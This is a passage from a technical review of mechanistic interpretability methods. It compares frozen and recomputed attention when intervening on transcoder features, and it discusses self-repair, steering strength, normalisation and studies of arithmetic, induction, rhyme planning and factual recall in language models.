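| $f$ deleted, attention recomputed | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 (on) |
| $f$ kept, new pattern inserted | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 (on) |

Write $Y_{00}$ for a result in the original run, $Y_{10}$ for the frozen run, $Y_{01}$ for the run with only the new pattern and $Y_{11}$ for the recomputed run. The total effect then splits exactly:

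$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = \underbrace{(Y_{10} - Y_{00})}_{\text{frozen effect}} + \underbrace{(Y_{01} - Y_{00})}_{\text{pattern-only effect}} + \underbrace{(Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

For $T$, this gives $-1.5 = -1.5 - 0.5 + 0.5$. The new pattern alone would lower $T$ by 0.5, but deleting the content has already removed everything, so the interaction adds 0.5 back to correct for the overlap. For $h$, the split is $1.0 = 0 + 1.0 + 0$, so the whole effect comes from the pattern. The pattern-mediated effect is always the pattern-only effect plus the interaction, so it can be zero even when both of those are nonzero, as it is for $T$.

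Thresholds can make the effects of content and attention pattern interact even when their changes to a feature's input simply add. Suppose that deleting one feature raises an inactive feature's input from 1.0 to 1.3 through content alone and from 1.0 to 1.3 through the pattern alone. With a threshold of 1.5, neither change activates the feature, but together they raise its input to 1.6 and it activates. Crediting either route with the whole activation would be a mistake, so it helps to record each feature's input as well as its activation.

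In a full model, every head can change its pattern, and a change in one layer alters the queries and keys in the next, so the fourth run inserts a whole set of recorded patterns. An experimenter can also insert one head's new pattern at a time to find out which heads matter, although the separate effects may not add up to the total effect.

### Measuring recruitment

The features of interest are those that turn on when the model recomputes attention but not when attention is frozen. The comparison with the frozen run is necessary because features can turn on there too, for example when the patch removes something that inhibited them. Ameisen and colleagues note that even their local replacement model, which has fixed attention patterns, can respond to a perturbation by activating features that were off before.

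Identifying recruited features requires a rule for when a feature counts as active. A transcoder with learned thresholds provides one, but that rule includes features that barely exceed their thresholds, and Ameisen and colleagues observe that weak activations often have no single clear meaning. A stricter rule could require a feature to reach, say, a tenth of its typical maximum. For features that were already weakly active, the experimenter also has to decide how large an increase counts as recruitment. A conclusion is not strong if small changes to these cut-offs would change it.

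The overlap between two sets of features is the number they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose freezing attention recruits 40 features, recomputing it recruits 60, and 30 are common to both. The overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. Including 1,000 features that were active throughout raises it to 1,030/1,070, or 0.96, which nearly hides the difference, so it makes sense to compare only the recruited features.

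Some of these features might have turned on after any disturbance of similar size. To estimate how many, the experimenter can repeat the procedure with randomly chosen features from the same layers and positions, matched for how much their removal changes the output. If removing the matched features turns on just as many others, or the same ones, the experimenter has learned little about the feature under study.

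### Steering strength and normalisation

Researchers often patch with values that the model would never produce. Ameisen and colleagues typically multiply features by −1 instead of setting them to zero, and say that they often need negative values to change the output meaningfully. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect, so they changed the factor to −5. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their patches capture only part of the mechanism.

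For recruitment, the factor can decide the answer. This is what happens to $h$ in the worked example when the model recomputes attention:

| Factor applied to $f$ | Value of $f$ | Weight on B | Input to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 (off) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.46 (off) |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 (on) |
| −1 | −2 | 0.75 | 3.0 (on) |
| −4 | −8 | 0.99 | 3.95 (on) |

A feature that receives the same input as $h$ but has a threshold of 2.5 would stay off when the experimenter deletes $f$ and turn on when the experimenter multiplies $f$ by −1. It would look as though $f$ normally keeps that feature off, but no prompt could produce this result because $f$ can't be negative in an ordinary run. Testing several factors, including mild ones, shows which features respond within the natural range.

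Normalisation can also turn features on without any change in attention. Suppose a patch removes a large vector and the size of the residual stream falls from 10 to 8. Dividing by 8 instead of 10 makes everything left in the stream 25% larger in the next layer's input. A feature with an input of 1.3 and a threshold of 1.5 now receives about 1.63 and activates. A fair comparison has to treat the denominators the same way in both runs. If they are fixed in the run with frozen attention but recalculated in the run with recomputed attention, the difference between the runs mixes the effects of normalisation and attention.

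### Self-repair

When researchers remove an important component from a language model, performance often drops less than expected because other components make up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can look like evidence of a specific connection between the removed component and those that become active afterward, even though they may be compensating for the damage. Two studies from 2026 examine self-repair closely, but in models' own attention heads and neurons rather than in transcoder features.

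In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup components in GPT-2 small. Their main task uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that help write the right name and eight backup heads. When Gong and colleagues remove the three main heads, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names falls only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

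Their method measures how much removing each head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed, because an unused backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model. It ranks heads by how much this effect increases. The ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model and 0.5 for guessing.

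Gong and colleagues also run a matched control, which studies of recruited features need. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they choose the 16 that best match the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads gives a score of only 0.40 ± 0.13 for finding the backups, so the response depends on which heads they remove, not just on how much they disturb the model. Normalisation adds noise in this case rather than producing the result. When they hold the normalisation denominators fixed, the score for the main heads rises from 0.941 to 0.983, because the backups keep about 80% of their increase while the other heads' increases disappear.

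The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking correlates with measured repair in the expected direction in 11, but the average correlation is only 0.123.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether removing a component switches on its backups. They argue that the compensating components already opposed the removed one in the intact model, and that the removal merely releases this opposition. To test this, they vary a component's strength gradually instead of only deleting it.

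They ask four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements are true or false, and pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the key fact. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different doses, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for that statement, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measure how much another unit $r$ contributes to the right verdict, and fit a straight line:

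$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit opposes the core and supports the verdict more as the core weakens. A backup that activates only after a failure should instead give a line that stays flat up to some point and then rises. Of 81 units, 68 have a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes are negative. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predict the results at one half and minus one half fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads follow a line, all with negative slopes.

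Ahmad and colleagues chose their units partly because the words those units promote or suppress were related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other units. Also, four of the five experiments in which they fit lines concern a single task. Still, gradual release fits some of Gong and colleagues' results too. The backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads, so they weren't entirely inactive.

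A transcoder feature's threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. In the worked example, $h$'s input rises smoothly as $f$ weakens, but $h$'s activation stays at 0 until the input crosses the threshold, then jumps. The head was bringing information from B to $h$ throughout, so the jump reflects the threshold more than the connection.

The dose scale also shows how strong common patches are. If a feature is active on one prompt and zero on its counterpart, multiplying it by $M$ corresponds to a dose of $2M - 1$. Deleting the feature gives −1, the same as swapping in its value from the other prompt. A factor of −1 gives −3, and the −4 that Hanna and colleagues applied to the Texas features gives −9. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond −1, and they treat their linear fits as reliable only between −1 and 1. Patches beyond −1 can show that a feature is able to control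 the output, but they are a poor guide to what normally turns on when the feature is absent.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. But their main intervention swaps a neuron's value instead of deleting it, and a swap doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. Normalisation could have a larger effect when neurons are deleted.

### Testing whether a recruited feature is used

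A feature can turn on without affecting the answer. Its output may point in a direction that no later component reads, or another feature may cancel it. To find out, the experimenter repeats the intervention with attention recomputed, but holds the recruited feature at the value it had on the original prompt. Gong and colleagues define the repair that a component $u$ carries after the removal of a set $S$ in this way:

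$$\mathrm{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{remove } S) - m(\text{remove } S,\ \text{hold } u)$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the gap between the right and wrong answers. Suppose each unit of $h$ adds 0.5 to the correct logit. After the deletion of $f$, $h$ has an activation of 2.0 and adds 1.0. Holding $h$ at zero removes that 1.0, which shows that the model was using it. If the logit doesn't change, $h$ turned on but made no difference to this output.

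Gong and colleagues apply the test to groups of eight heads after removing the three main ones. Holding the heads their method selects at their original outputs removes 0.90 ± 0.07 of the gap between the names, compared with 0.57 ± 0.09 for the documented backups and 0.27 ± 0.37 for random heads. For the eight heads chosen by a related score, which gives more weight to large effects after the removal, the figure is only 0.03 ± 0.08. A component can therefore have a large effect in the damaged model without contributing to the repair.

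It is safer to hold near-duplicate transcoder features fixed as a group, since one may take over when the experimenter suppresses another. Holding an equal number of other recruited features fixed gives a baseline for the damage that any such restriction causes. Inserting the recruited features into an otherwise unmodified run separately tests whether they can change the output without the patch's other effects.

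A feature that passes these tests is part of how the modified model produces its answer. It was off on the original prompt, so it contributed nothing there, but it may have mattered that the feature stayed off. In the example, $h$ stayed off because $f$ kept the head's attention on A.

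## Does recomputing attention recruit different features on different tasks?

A limited search of arXiv found no study that answers this question directly by making the same change to transcoder features with attention frozen and with attention recomputed, and comparing the results on several tasks. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but without one there are no counts of recruited features (those that turn on because of an intervention) to compare.

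Several studies intervene on transcoder features in different tasks. They show how well the interventions work and which features each task uses, but, with one partial exception, they can't show how much of an effect came from changes in attention patterns.

### Swapping one fact for another

The largest set of interventions is in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revision of the 2025 probe prompting paper mentioned earlier. Birardi and Paulo made 44,596 swaps on Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder. They built the graphs with attention frozen but let the model recompute it during the swaps.

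Their prompts are questions about the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the artist behind a painting. Each involves an input, an intermediate fact and an answer, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin.

To find the features for each of these, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts. Fixed rules then group features by the words they respond to. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a Texas group, and one that peaks on function words just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. A swap multiplies the original entity's features by −2 and the target entity's features by 20, unless a search finds a better factor for the target. The swap succeeds if the target answer appears in the model's continuation.

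The researchers tried all seven combinations of input, intermediate and answer features, and kept the best result for each pair of entities:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

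The random sets match the labelled ones in number of features and layer but come from outside the concept groups. The other baseline consists of the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, added until their total influence matches that of the labelled set. Both baselines also include a search over steering strengths, but the choice among seven combinations is available only for the labelled features, so they have more chances to succeed.

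Some of the figures conflict. Another table in the paper gives 50.0% for the labelled features on the same 132 product pairs. The random rate for state capitals is 4.6% before the search over strengths and 0.7% after it, although a search that keeps the best result can't lower the rate. Neither discrepancy changes which method does best. On paintings, the influence baseline covers only 56 pairs and does not differ statistically significantly from the labelled features (p = 0.23). The three smaller tasks each draw all their pairs from only 10 or 12 entities, so one badly labelled entity can affect many pairs.

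Removing an answer was much easier than installing a new one. At the default settings, random features suppressed the original answer in 83% of state-capital swaps, compared with 93% for labelled features. In book swaps, the figures were 88% for random features and 64% for labelled ones. An answer's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that the ablated features encoded it.

### The missing frozen run

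Birardi and Paulo suggest that some of the misses plausibly occur because attention is frozen in the graphs but recomputed in the swaps. Their design can't test this because it has no swaps with frozen attention. They would need to repeat each swap with the same features and strengths while holding the attention patterns fixed. If a failed swap then succeeded, the change in attention would have caused the original failure. Recomputed attention may also have made some swaps succeed that would fail with frozen patterns, so even the direction of the effect is unknown without the second run.

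A frozen run would also test only part of their suggestion, because the mismatch could matter earlier, when the researchers choose which features to change. In a graph with frozen attention, a feature that matters mainly because it affects attention patterns may fall below the cut-off and be left out of the groups. Testing this would require a graph that includes the computation of attention patterns.

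Birardi and Paulo consider success with free attention stronger evidence than success with frozen attention, because freezing guarantees some direct effects. That is a fair reason to leave attention free. But they measured the model's output text, not which later features activated, so their results can't show whether the four tasks recruit different features.

### Features that steer attention

The partial exception is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studies Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using per-layer transcoders. It builds its graphs with frozen attention, but one experiment measures how attention changes when features change.

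In that experiment, the models complete rhyming couplets. According to the researchers, "near end of line" features in the larger models become active late in the second line and make certain heads attend to the end of the first line. "End of line" features there help attract the attention, and the heads copy features for the rhyming sound into the second line. If so, the line-end features act on the QK circuit, and the OV circuit moves the rhyme features.

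The researchers used couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. When they multiplied the "end of line" features on the first line by −5, rhyming accuracy fell from 100% to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Doing the same to the "near end of line" features in the second line had a similar effect. The text remained fluent, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

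They then multiplied the "near end of line" features by −6, recorded the attention patterns, and picked out the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell the most. In a separate run, they left the features alone and redirected those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the marker that begins the sequence. Rhyming accuracy fell well below 100%, but was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they changed the features directly.

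This experiment resembles the pattern-only run in the previous section, except that the researchers imposed a simplified pattern on five heads rather than the full recomputed one. It is good evidence that changing where these heads attend impairs rhyming. The remaining effect could pass through other heads or later MLP features. The researchers do not report running the same test on five other heads, and they chose these five using a steering factor far outside the natural range.

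They also studied grammatical agreement, where the correct word depends on a later one. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an" because "accountant" comes next. The graphs contain planning features for "accountant" at the last word of the prompt. Setting such features to zero reduced the probability of "an" on prompts the models had got right, and multiplying them by 5 raised it on prompts they had got wrong. The effect on "a", the more common article, was close to zero. Amplifying random features from the same position didn't help. A task with "is" and "are" gave similar results, but in Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", changing the planning features had little effect.

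For some tasks, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding the model's other features fixed. This made the planning features' effects on "a" and "an" much weaker. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, they replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, to see whether the model would switch to the new noun's measure word (a counting word like "head" in "four head of cattle"). The model switched in up to 52.2% of cases, and about half as often with the other features fixed.

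They conclude that later features pass on much of the planning features' influence. This doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because they don't say whether they also froze the attention patterns in the restricted runs. If they did, the difference includes both the response of later MLP features and any change in attention.

Couplets may well depend more on the QK circuit than agreement does, because the model has to find a particular word in the previous line. But the researchers redirected attention only in the couplet task. Attention heads also have to gather the job description before an "accountant" feature can activate, and those heads may rely on features to find the right words.

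### How much do tasks share features?

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different tasks use different features, which can be studied without counts of recruited features. It looks at systems that let a language model store facts between conversations. Its main example, the open-source framework mem0, uses the model for three operations. "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a memory, and "Read" answers a question from retrieved memories.

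They froze attention when building the graphs, but the main text doesn't say whether they also froze it during the interventions. For each operation, they set the ten features that recur most often across its graphs to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. The "causal gap" is the difference between this change and the one from random features in the same layers. They also compared the 30 most recurrent features for each operation, using the overlap measure from the previous section. The last two columns give the number of shared features that each overlap implies:

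| Qwen-3 model | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Shared by Write and Read | Shared by Write and Manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

At 0.6 billion parameters, the confidence intervals for Write and Read include zero. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them, and these abilities appear in the same order in Gemma-3 models. But the smallest model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it must have extracted and used some facts. Its attention heads may have copied them from the text with little help from MLP features, or the computation may have been spread over more than ten features.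 The researchers limit their claim to the MLP pathway they traced.

The wording and format of the prompts also affect which features appear. Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with A-MEM, another memory framework that uses different instructions and stores memories in a different form. Across model sizes, the Read operations in the two frameworks shared 11 to 14 of their top 30 features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the Manage operations shared none, just as Write and Manage shared none within mem0. Low overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that two tasks need different computations, because different prompts for roughly the same task can also produce it.

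An overlap of 0.3 between two tasks would mean little if prompts within each task overlapped by about the same amount. When Birardi and Paulo compared the feature sets of different entities in the same task, the average overlap was 0.47 for state capitals, 0.36 for products, 0.31 for books and 0.29 for paintings. For products, it fell from 0.50 in early layers to 0.16 in late ones.

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) look for features shared by questions about different years and subjects. They work mainly with Gemma 2 2B and build graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024. Among the features active on the year itself, 31 appear in every graph, all in layers 4 to 7. These represent general patterns such as four-digit numbers used as years. Other features are specific to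 a year, and some link a period to events or people, including a layer 7 feature for the coronavirus pandemic.

It is less surprising that the 31 features recur across subjects given that a feature on the year token can respond only to that token and the ones before it. If a prompt opens with "In 2020", the words that show whether the question is about sport or politics come later and can't affect that feature.

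To test the 31 features, the researchers replaced each activation $n$ with $-2(n+1)$. They compared the probability of answers for the stated year with that of "relative" answers, which fit a question about the most recent case. For 2020, the relative answers were 0.052 less probable than the stated-year answers before the change and 0.036 more probable after it. Changing 31 arbitrarily chosen features instead left the relative answers 0.050 less probable, almost the same as before, but reduced the accuracy of the answers.

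This is evidence that the features help tie an answer to a date, but it doesn't show how. The heads could be copying different content from the same word or attending elsewhere, as with the Texas and California features in the previous section. Govindan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs, which freeze attention, show what information moved but not why. They specify the new activations used in the intervention but not how they treated attention.

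### Competing explanations for differences between tasks

The four studies all freeze attention in their graphs but differ in what they disclose about their interventions:

| Study | Tasks | Attention during interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Capitals, books, products, paintings | Recomputed |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Agreement, couplets | Recomputed in the run that measured attention, otherwise not stated |
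| Mao and colleagues | Memory operations | Not stated in the main text |
| Govindan and colleagues | Questions about particular years | Not stated in the description of the method |

The differences in success rates and causal gaps, and the low overlap between memory operations, are measured results. It remains conjecture that recomputing attention causes any of these differences or recruits different features on different tasks. The couplet experiment shows that attention patterns matter for one task, but without an equivalent test on another task, it can't show that they matter more for couplets than for other tasks.

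Success rates may differ because some tasks rely on the QK circuit more than others. Transcoder quality could also explain the difference, because researchers can't select features that the transcoder failed to learn. In Birardi and Paulo's study, the painting task has both the lowest success rate and the highest share of error nodes, at 17%. A first name such as "Claude" also has many associations unrelated to painting, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. Any of these problems could lower the success rate without a change in attention.

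*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* raises a similar issue in the task with "is" and "are". Planning features are common when the answer is a small number, especially 1, and rarer for larger numbers. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack features for the larger numbers or the transcoders miss them. The same doubt applies to the Spanish task, where they attribute the weak effects mainly to a shortage of planning features.

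The choice of features can affect the success of a swap more than the choice of task. On books, changing the features for the book and author succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but also changing the features for the character reduced this to 5.6%. On state capitals, adding the third group of features reduced success from 43.6% to 31.5%. Capitals appear far easier to swap than books when all three groups are changed, but books have a slightly higher success rate when the best result for each pair is used.

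The number of features removed also affects comparisons. When Mao and colleagues removed 100 features instead of ten, the causal gap for Write grew from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model but barely changed in the 4-billion one. Always removing ten features can therefore make a computation look weaker than it is when it is spread across more features.

Changing the steering strength can even reverse a result. Mao and colleagues amplified the Write and Read features while running the full memory system on the 4-billion-parameter model. A factor of 5 cut the share of facts recalled from 0.838 to 0.218, but a factor of 10 raised it to 0.866. In the entity swaps, the factors that worked clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. On some swaps to Oklahoma, a factor of 20 made the model begin with a fragment of computer code, while a factor of 5 produced the right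 capital. If two tasks have different best strengths, testing both at the same strength can create a difference unrelated to attention.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could choose features by the same rule for each task and run every intervention at several strengths, with attention frozen and with it recomputed, using matched random features as a control. If the gap between the frozen and recomputed runs were consistently larger for couplets than for state capitals, including at mild strengths and with a second transcoder, the most likely explanation would be that the model relies more on the QK circuit for couplets. If the ranking of the tasks changed with the transcoder or the steering factor, the difference would probably come from the method.

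## How can one tell whether attention or features carry out a computation?

Comparing frozen with recomputed attention shows how much of an effect passes through changes in the attention patterns, but not what the heads and the MLPs each contribute to the answer. When researchers say that a component "does" part of a task, they may mean that it contains some information, moves it, transforms it, or determines where the model reads it from.

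### Four claims and their tests

| Claim about a component | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the information | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the information from its activations | Whether the model uses it |
| It moves the information | Block attention from one position to another | What the route carried |
| It transforms the information | Swap its output with its output on another prompt | Whether it produced the content or passed on what it received |
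| It decides where the information is read from | Swap only the attention pattern and keep the original content | Which features set the pattern |

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a case where probing gave the wrong impression. They trained ten-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model must output

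$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The models got 99.83% of the answers right on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

The formula suggests that the model first computes $B^D$, then divides $N$ by it, and so on. At the token that gives the digit position, a linear probe could predict $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a linear model that saw only $N$, $B$ and $D$. This seemed to confirm those steps, but the probes also did well on untrained networks, so some of this information was readable before training.

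To find out what the output positions receive from that token, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from those positions to the token. Accuracy fell to 32%, so the model relies on this route. They then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token with those from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the model always kept its original answer. When it differed only in $D$, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried only the digit position, because if it had carried $N/B^D$, changing $N$ or $B$ would also have affected the answer.

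Because they swapped keys and values together, their test doesn't distinguish between where the output positions attended and what they copied. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, describes a separate intervention for each. A key patch recomputes a head's attention scores with keys from another prompt. A value patch inserts values from another prompt but keeps the head's own attention weights. If the answer changes after a key patch, the head helps determine where the model reads from. If it changes after a value patch, the head moves content that the model uses.

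The usual way to block attention, also described in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, is to set the blocked scores to the most negative number available, so the softmax redistributes their weight among the other positions. In the earlier worked example, blocking position A would raise B's weight from 0.25 to 1 and the input to feature $h$ from 1.0 to 4.0, turning $h$ on. Any change in the answer could then come from the extra content from B rather than the missing content from A.

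Swapping a component's output also tests something different from removing it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use both tests on Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contain two symbols in varying numbers, which shifts the model's preference between two answer words. They set selected heads to zero and measure how much of the shift disappears. They then insert the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts and measure how much of the shift this reproduces. The shift may disappear after removal only because the model is damaged, while a swap may succeed even if other components would have maintained the shift without those heads. For one ordering of the symbols, removing a single head eliminated 91% of the shift, and swapping its output scored 97% for how closely it reproduced the shift.

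### When a feature only registers what a head delivered

A transcoder feature at the final position reads the residual stream there, which includes everything the heads have written. Suppose a head copies a name from earlier in the prompt and raises that name's logit by 3. A feature in the next MLP responds to the copied name and raises the logit by another 0.4. The feature is active, has a sensible label and has an edge to the output, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.4. Deleting the head's output lowers the logit by 3.4, because the feature responds to the name only after the head has copied it.

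Other features compute information that no attention head delivered. One addition feature mentioned earlier fires when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Suppose each digit adds 1.0 to the feature's input and its threshold is 1.5, so it fires only when both digits are present. If the feature then promotes answers ending in 5, it has computed the last digit of the sum from the two digits that attention heads delivered.

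To tell whether a feature computes something or just registers what attention heads deliver, an experimenter can swap what the heads deliver for each operand separately and then for both. A feature that follows only one operand probably just registers it, while a feature that depends on the combination may be computing something. The experimenter also has to check that the operands weren't combined earlier, since an MLP at another position might have already computed the last digit, in which case the head would have delivered the result.

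A component's strong signal for the right answer can be misleading too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines an arithmetic circuit in which the MLP at layer 31 has the strongest answer signal of any single MLP. The correct answer is among the top five vocabulary tokens decoded from its output 56.6% of the time, yet the paper classifies the MLP as causally redundant. The late attention head with the strongest answer signal puts more than four times as much attention on the beginning-of-sequence marker as on the operands, and removing it leaves accuracy at 100%. These components may only reflect an answer computed elsewhere. They could also be backups, since removing one component at a time can't rule out self-repair.

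### Copying and induction

There is strong evidence that induction in GPT-2 small depends on attention. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used the model's weights to measure how closely each component's write directions match the other components' read directions. Grouping the heads by these connections placed all five known induction heads in one community of 30 heads.

Wang tested the community on prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, but it can predict the second set by copying. The fall in average loss from the first set to the second is the induction gain. Wang then froze heads at their average output, which removes anything specific to the prompt:

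| Heads frozen | Share of induction gain removed |
|---|---|
| Community of 30 | 94.7% |
| Five known induction heads | 60.8% |
| Random sets, matched to the community by size and layer | 1.9% (median) |

The other 25 heads have little effect individually, and Wang concludes that they contain redundant mechanisms for induction. An analysis of only the five known heads would therefore underestimate attention's contribution. The test doesn't separate the effects of the QK and OV circuits, because freezing a head's output removes both. It also doesn't rule out a contribution from the MLPs, which kept running but received altered inputs.

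Features are less informative about which pathway is responsible. In a small, informal experiment on Gemma-2 2B, deleting the 50 sparse autoencoder features most associated with induction at layer 12 reduced copying accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, from a baseline of about 58%. Deleting the most damaging single head reduced it by about 6.6 points, and deleting random sets of 50 features reduced it by less than 1. Repeating the feature test with two retrained autoencoders gave drops of 18.8 and 12.2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

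Comparing fifty features with one head is uneven. More importantly, this autoencoder reads the residual stream, which contains the outputs of both heads and MLPs. Deleting its features removes copied content no matter which component wrote it, so a larger drop doesn't mean that the MLPs do more of the computation. Transcoder features suit this question better because they approximate MLP outputs, but their inputs still come partly from heads.

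In the same experiment, the result depended on the form of ablation. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the leading induction feature's activation by 57%, but replacing it with the head's average output increased the activation by 7%. A head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use, so zeroing its output can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the information the head carries. A claim that a head drives a feature therefore needs support from more than one kind of ablation.

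### Arithmetic

A common account of arithmetic in language models is that attention brings the operands to the last token and later MLPs produce the result. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) studied this in GPT-NeoX-20B with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". It used early decoding, which converts the residual stream at the last token into a next-token prediction after every attention and MLP layer. Each prediction shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that point.

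The first operand was the top prediction after some attention layer in 49% of prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. For larger sums, the correct result began to emerge around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer, 44. GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic, lacked this division between attention and MLPs. This is consistent with the idea that the division helps models calculate, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish it.

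Early decoding detects only information stored in a form close to the output vocabulary. In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands became the top prediction at any layer, although the model needs both. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the other was present in a less readable form. Information can also affect the output many layers before early decoding detects it. The plus sign became readable only at layer 37, but replacing the attention output at layer 14 with one from a subtraction prompt cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

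The replacement experiments support the claim that attention moves operands and operators. They changed attention outputs, not MLP outputs, so the claim that MLPs combine the operands rests mainly on early decoding.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for intermediate results of multi-step calculations in Llama 3.2 3B. The intermediate result became the top prediction at some layer in 63.6% of 4,401 prompts, and it always first did so after an MLP, not after attention. Removing attention in layer 0 made 95.7% of answers wrong, but such an early ablation could disrupt almost any task, so this result is weak evidence about arithmetic in particular.

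*All for One* (2025) gives more direct evidence about where the calculation happens. It prevented the early layers from processing the specific inputs, let information reach the last token in only a few middle layers, and forced the remaining computation to happen at that token. The restricted model was still highly accurate on a wide variety of mental arithmetic tasks. This shows that a late calculation at the last token is enough for these tasks, but it doesn't separate the contributions of that token's attention heads and MLPs.

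### Factual recall

Earlier studies of GPT-style models found that recalling a fact depends mainly on early MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and reported that early attention instead contributed more than the MLPs in those based on Qwen.

The restoration test adds noise to the subject so that the model recalls the fact less reliably, then restores one module's original output and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Restoring early MLPs had a large effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2 1B, whereas restoring early attention had a large effect in Qwen-2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen.

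A severing test gave a different result. It restores the hidden state but keeps one kind of module at its noisy values, so that the recovered information can't pass through it. Choe and colleagues applied this to the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Recovery lost when MLPs are severed | Recovery lost when attention is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
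| Llama-3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

By this measure, MLPs matter more in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing attention underestimates its role because information can take other routes. In a third test, they set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero across five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced that number in the Qwen-based models, and they take this as confirmation that early attention contributes more than the MLPs.

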